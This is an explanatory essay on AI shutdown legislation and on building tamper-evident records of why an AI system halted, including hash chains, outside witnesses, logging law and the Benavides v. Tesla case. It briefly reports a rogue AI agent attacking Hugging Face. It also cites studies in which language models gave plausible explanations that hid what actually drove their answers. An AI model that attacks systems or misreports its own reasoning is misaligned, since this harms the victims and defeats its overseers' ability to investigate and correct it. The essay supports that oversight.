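Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point out that no American law guarantees that the biggest AI companies can shut down their own systems. A release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the Act's two sponsors, includes a statement that Congress should fix this before a crisis forces it to, and another that developers who can halt their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes work. The second claim is plausible for hospitals, which have good reason to reject an agent they can't stop.

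Critics fear that the government could misuse this power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it, and the same worry would apply to any later administration. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the halt itself, officials would get no direct access to its servers, and they could begin with a milder measure than a shutdown. These limits only partly answer the critics. A company facing penalties of $20 million a day has little practical choice but to comply, so protection against misuse depends mostly on the courts.

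The American government has already used export controls to halt AI models. Its June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of them. According to Perez, the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected to the process but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear and fair statute. A law that listed the triggers for a halt, set a deadline for review and gave access to a court would be better. But it would restrain the government only if officials had to use it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not prevent them from using export controls again.

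Another objection is that a legal requirement creates false assurance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that companies may meet the government's minimum and stop there, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety". The bill's text partly supports him, since it provides for an audit after an emergency order but no regular test before one. Congress could fix this by requiring yearly drills, and California's recommendations already include a demonstration that the shutdown works.

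Thierer also doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyber-attack. At Hugging Face, officials would not have known which company to order to halt until OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. An order also could not halt copies of a model that its developer has released for anyone to download. The power to order a halt seems more useful when a danger lasts for weeks, officials know its source and the company disputes the risk.

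When Senator Rand Paul blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The high thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act mostly resolve his concern about doctors' own duties, but they don't help a doctor whose prescription software runs on a model that the government halts. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported similar concerns about businesses that depend on these models.

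The bill addresses dependent services, but mainly at the wrong stage. When writing the general rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model. When issuing an emergency order, the secretary would have to consult officials responsible for commerce and intelligence, but not those responsible for hospitals, transport or energy. The company would have to notify users only as far as practicable, and the notice could come after the halt. Consulting the relevant departments as well would take little time if those departments already had a list of the services that can't tolerate a sudden stop.

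A mistaken order could also last a week before the first review ended, if the company took the full 48 hours to object and the secretary took the full five days to respond. A hospital that used the model for triage would need a fallback its staff could keep running for at least that long.

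## How can the reason for a halt be recorded so that it cannot be altered unnoticed?

Anyone who has to lift a shutdown order, repair a faulty machine or decide who pays for an injury needs to know why the system stopped. Most of the evidence is in logs, the records that software writes as it runs. An ordinary log is a file that the computer's administrator can usually edit without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect that someone has changed or deleted an entry, though it can't prevent the edit.

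### What a halt record contains

An entry such as "emergency stop, 02:14" is of little use to an investigator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record about each action an AI agent takes, including the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects and the software versions. A halt record also needs the trigger and its measured value, the state the system reached and the name of whoever allowed the restart.

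The sample below is for the waterworks tank from the first section, where an automatic rule closes the valve once the water is 90 centimetres below the rim.

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt | 02:14:10 | Trigger: level rule, limit 90 cm below rim, measured 86 cm. Last three readings: 106, 96, 86 cm. Software: level rule 3.2, AI controller 7.1. Ordered by: the rule, no person. Under way: filling at full speed, 200 litres still to come |
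| 2. State reached | 02:14:36 | Valve closed, flow zero, water 60 cm below rim. Fallback: standby tank at a fixed dose |
| 3. Restart | 03:05:00 | Shift supervisor allows filling by hand after checking the level with a dipstick (60 cm). AI controller stays off |

The record needs three entries because nobody knows at 02:14:10 where the water will settle or who will approve a restart, and nobody should fill in blanks later. The earlier readings help an investigator tell a real rise from a sensor fault. Here the level climbed steadily, whereas a jump from 106 to 86 in one step would have suggested a sensor fault. The version numbers matter because the supplier may have updated the controller by the time anyone investigates.

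### Chaining the entries together

A hash function is a calculation that turns a record of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record *r* and on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

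*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who linked documents this way to show when each one existed.

A toy function that can be worked by hand shows the effect. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. One number stands for each entry in the sample: 86 for the level at the trigger, 60 for the final level and 305 for the restart at 03:05. The chain starts from an agreed value of 500, so the first sum is 500 × 31 + 86 = 15,586. Dividing that by 997 leaves a remainder of 631, which is the first fingerprint.

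Suppose the site must report any halt in which the water comes within 70 centimetres of the rim. To avoid filing the report, a manager changes the recorded 60 to 75.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 631 | 631 |
| 2 | 60 | 678 | 693 |
| 3 | 305 | 386 | 851 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 693 for the second entry, where the log still has 678. The manager can overwrite the 678, but then the third entry no longer matches, because its fingerprint came from the old value. He has to replace every fingerprint up to the end of the log. (A real log needs a function like SHA-256, because the toy one is easy to fool. A reading of 1,057 would also give 678.)

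### Why someone outside needs a fingerprint

A manager with full control of the log can quickly replace all the fingerprints, and the new chain is as consistent as the original. He could also delete the third entry to hide who approved the restart, and the first two would still match. Or he could show different investigators two different versions of the log, which cryptographers call equivocation.

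Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these attacks on a log of 10,000 events, with ten attempts of each kind. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing those on the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. It detected none of the ten forked histories. The full system, which also stored fingerprints on a public blockchain, detected every attempt.

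The log becomes trustworthy when someone the manager doesn't control holds its latest fingerprint. If the regulator received the fingerprint 386 at 03:05, a rewritten chain ending in 851 or a shortened one ending in 678 won't match it.

A digital signature shows which key approved an entry, but an insider who has the key can sign a forgery. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey proposed deriving a new key after every entry and destroying the old one, so that an intruder who breaks in later can't forge earlier entries. A timestamping service goes further by having an outside company sign the fingerprint together with the time. Write-once storage prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted until a set date, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests copying the latest fingerprint there. Some products let an administrator lift the lock, so it is worth checking who can do this.

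A Merkle tree makes a long log easier to check. The software combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint called the root remains. To show that one entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints on the path to the root. In a log of 80 million events, this proof takes about 3 kilobytes, according to *Right to History* (2026). A hospital could therefore prove to a regulator that a halt was logged without revealing any other patient's data. A second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Witnesses who compare roots can use it to detect whether they were given conflicting versions of the log.

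Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain as the witness to a record when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral one. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who did. A hospital and its supplier can agree on a neutral witness in their contract.

Their recorder also groups events into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests, and publishes one fingerprint per batch. An agent that has stopped produces no more events to fill the batch, so the entry explaining the halt could remain unprotected for hours. The recorder should close the batch and publish its fingerprint as soon as the agent halts.

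### What it costs

In the same tests, plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, while the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The protection added about 27 microseconds, although the paper's abstract incorrectly gives the full 48 as added time. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch. Publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network linked to the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work but assumed the fees, and most of the events were synthetic.

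Other measurements suggest that speed is not an obstacle either. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than adding entries to an unprotected list in memory, but far faster than most AI systems act. For small devices, *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second and memory use of less than 5 megabytes for 100,000 records.

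Logging one 512-byte event a second produces about 16 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Video and laser scans are much bulkier, so a vehicle can fingerprint all of its sensor data but keep only the minutes around a halt or collision. It has to keep a generous number of minutes, because a fingerprint can confirm that a recording is genuine but can't recreate a deleted one.

### Power cuts and clocks

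A halt that cuts the power may also switch off the recorder before it has written down the reason for the halt. The recorder therefore needs a battery, or a capacitor that keeps it running long enough to finish the entry. The system should halt whether or not the entry is complete. If the recorder also writes a short "still running" entry every second, an investigator can tell to within a second when recording stopped.

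Inaccurate clocks cause subtler errors. Suppose the waterworks valve keeps its own log and its clock is three seconds behind. It receives the command to close at 02:14:11 but records 02:14:08, two seconds before the reading that triggered the command. An investigator might conclude that somebody closed the valve by hand. Setting all the clocks from a common source reduces this problem, and logging each clock's measured error lets an investigator correct for any remaining difference.

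A hash chain preserves only the order in which the recorder received events. If a valve sends its message before a pump does, but a slow network delivers it second, the chain will permanently record the wrong order. Each device should number its own messages so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence.

### Entries that nobody wrote

An unbroken chain shows that nobody changed the log's entries, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. To find missing events, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing an agent's log with a second record that the agent does not write.

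Zhao illustrates the remedy with an invented law-firm agent whose operator claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation click in its chat window. The mail gateway's log shows that the email was sent, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for it. Because three different systems wrote these logs, comparing them reveals the missing permission, which the agent's log alone would not show. For another email, the permission server's records are lost. Zhao calls this case undecidable, which is fairer than treating a missing record as proof of wrongdoing.

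The same comparison can test whether a halt worked. In the earlier example of the hospitals' ordering agent, the agent's log would show that it stopped at 2:30, but the suppliers' logs would show orders still arriving at 2:45.

### Personal data that has to be erased

A halt record from an insulin pump contains a patient's glucose readings, and privacy law may require the hospital to erase them. Deleting the entry would break the hash chain. The usual solution is to encrypt the readings, put only their hash in the chain, and later destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that clears the encrypted contents after the retention period and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain can still be verified, and the log still shows what decision was made.

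Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Destroying only the event's key therefore achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can recreate it. They leave open whether destroying keys satisfies European privacy law.

The fingerprint can reveal the data it was made from. A glucose reading has only a few hundred plausible values, so an employee could fingerprint each one and see which matches. Adding a secret random number to the reading before fingerprinting prevents this, provided the hospital destroys that number along with the key.

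### When an authentic record is wrong

A tamper-evident log can still be wrong, because it only reveals changes made after an entry was recorded. If one of the faulty Abbott sensors reads 4.0 when the patient's glucose is 9.0, the pump's log will show a low reading followed by a suspension that looks correct. Cruise's software recorded a side impact when its car had hit a pedestrian head-on, and a hash chain would have preserved that error.

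An investigator therefore needs evidence from outside the faulty part, such as a finger-prick test, a second sensor or the dipstick at the waterworks. The record should keep the cause logged at the time of the halt separate from the cause found by the investigation. For example, the log might list "low glucose" as the trigger, and the investigator might add an entry three weeks later identifying a sensor fault. Overwriting the first entry with the second would hide the information the machine acted on.

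Records of human approvals have a similar limit. As Zhao points out, a logged click shows that someone used a particular account to confirm an action, but not what that person understood or intended.

Language models readily explain their own actions, but their explanations may have little to do with what caused those actions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when its Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint, it acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a hospital shouldn't rely on an agent's own account to establish the cause of an incident.

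Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it varies between versions and some suppliers forbid customers to log it. This seems too strict for an investigation, where the reasoning can offer leads. It belongs in the file, labelled as the model's output.

Rerunning the model is a better test. If the record holds the exact inputs and the model version, an investigator can correct the stock figure from 90 bags to 900 and see whether the agent still orders more. A language model's output usually varies somewhat at random, so the investigator has to run it many times with each figure. The test also requires access to the same model, which the hospital may lose if the supplier or a government withdraws it.

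### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The maker and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*; Article 26(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A hospital whose supplier holds all the logs therefore needs a contract that gives it copies. The logging duties begin on the same dates as the duty to provide a stop.

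Vehicle and medical rules are older and more specific. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate data store that records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency stop. US rules specify what an event data recorder, the "black box" in most new cars, must capture in a crash. The US health-privacy law HIPAA and the FDA's rules on electronic records cover medical data.

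| Rule | What the system must record | How long the record lasts | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months | No method specified |
| UN Regulation 157 | Each event, its reason, the date and time, and the software version | Oldest entries give way to new ones; a note suggests room for 2,500, or about six months | "Adequate protection" against manipulation |
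| US event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts and other data around a crash | Locked after an airbag opens; other crashes may be overwritten | The lock |
| HIPAA | Activity in systems that hold patient data | No period that clearly covers the logs | Left to the hospital |
| FDA electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | As long as the record itself | Changes must not hide earlier entries |

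Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a halt record, since it covers both the stop and its reason. But its times need only be accurate to one second, which is too coarse for a stop like the Cruise car's, which lasted a twentieth of a second before the car moved again. The American recorder has much finer timing, but the rule doesn't require it to store the date or anything about the automated system's decisions. The rule does require a field that shows whether the recorder finished writing the file, and other halt records could include the same field.

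The FDA's rule gives the strongest protection, but it applies to records that drug and device makers keep for the agency, such as trial data, and generally not to a hospital's own charts. Federal certification of health-record software has required the software to detect changes to its audit log, but those logs mainly show who opened or altered a patient's record, not necessarily why a committee switched off a sepsis model.

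Perez found that none of the forty AI laws, standards and policies in his survey fully sets out what an organisation must preserve after a stop. American guidance from NIST does advise organisations to document each deactivation, look for its root cause and keep material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, according to myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*.

None of these records is permanent. A tamper-evident log can make changes to its entries detectable while it exists, and its deletion detectable if an outside party holds a fingerprint of it. Six months is a short time to keep records of a serious injury, since lawsuits often begin years later. A sensible policy would automatically keep everything connected with a halt or an injury for as long as someone could bring a claim, and let routine entries expire. Very old logs also need new timestamps, because today's hash functions and signature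 methods may become breakable.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash shows how a record can survive intact and still be unavailable for years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

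The car had packed its camera and sensor data into a "collision snapshot" and uploaded it to Tesla within moments. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. After that, the company that might be liable had the only copy that anyone could easily find.

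About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching on such a computer can start a software update that overwrites data, so forensic examiners first copy the storage and work from the copy.

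According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In October 2024, experts for the plaintiffs recovered the whole snapshot from the car's computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it. A hacker working with them found the key data within minutes on a forensic copy.

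The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy the evidence, and asked the judge to rule against it without a trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data, and she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for recovering and testing it. It is unclear whether Tesla's copy of the snapshot was ever deleted. The order states that the snapshot was on Tesla's servers all along, but Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

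A hash chain alone would have changed little, because the dispute was about whether Tesla had the snapshot, not whether someone had edited it. A receipt from Tesla's server, still stored on the car's computer, exposed the company's mistake. If the car had also sent the snapshot's fingerprint and that receipt to an independent body on the night of the crash, Tesla could not have concluded four years later that the upload never happened. The car could also have kept its copy of the snapshot until someone other than Tesla had one. At Cruise, by contrast, the recordings of the crash were available, but the company left the crucial part out of its reports.

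The retention periods in the table would not have helped either. The family sued almost two years after the crash, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have deleted them about 18 months before the lawsuit. A standard event data recorder also would not have settled what the cameras detected.

The two sides still disagreed after the data was recovered. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at the reported speed. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

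In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, making its share of the damages about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jurors. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that two experts in vehicle data focused instead on poor driver monitoring and Tesla's failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in November Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to overturn it.

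The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not recover it from a similar accident today. Tighter access controls protect a record from tampering, but they also keep out independent examiners. Regulation 157 addresses this by requiring that investigators be able to read the vehicle's data store through a standard connector, even after a severe crash or a loss of power. Hospitals and warehouses could ask for the same when they buy an AI system, so that they can read the halt record without the supplier's help.
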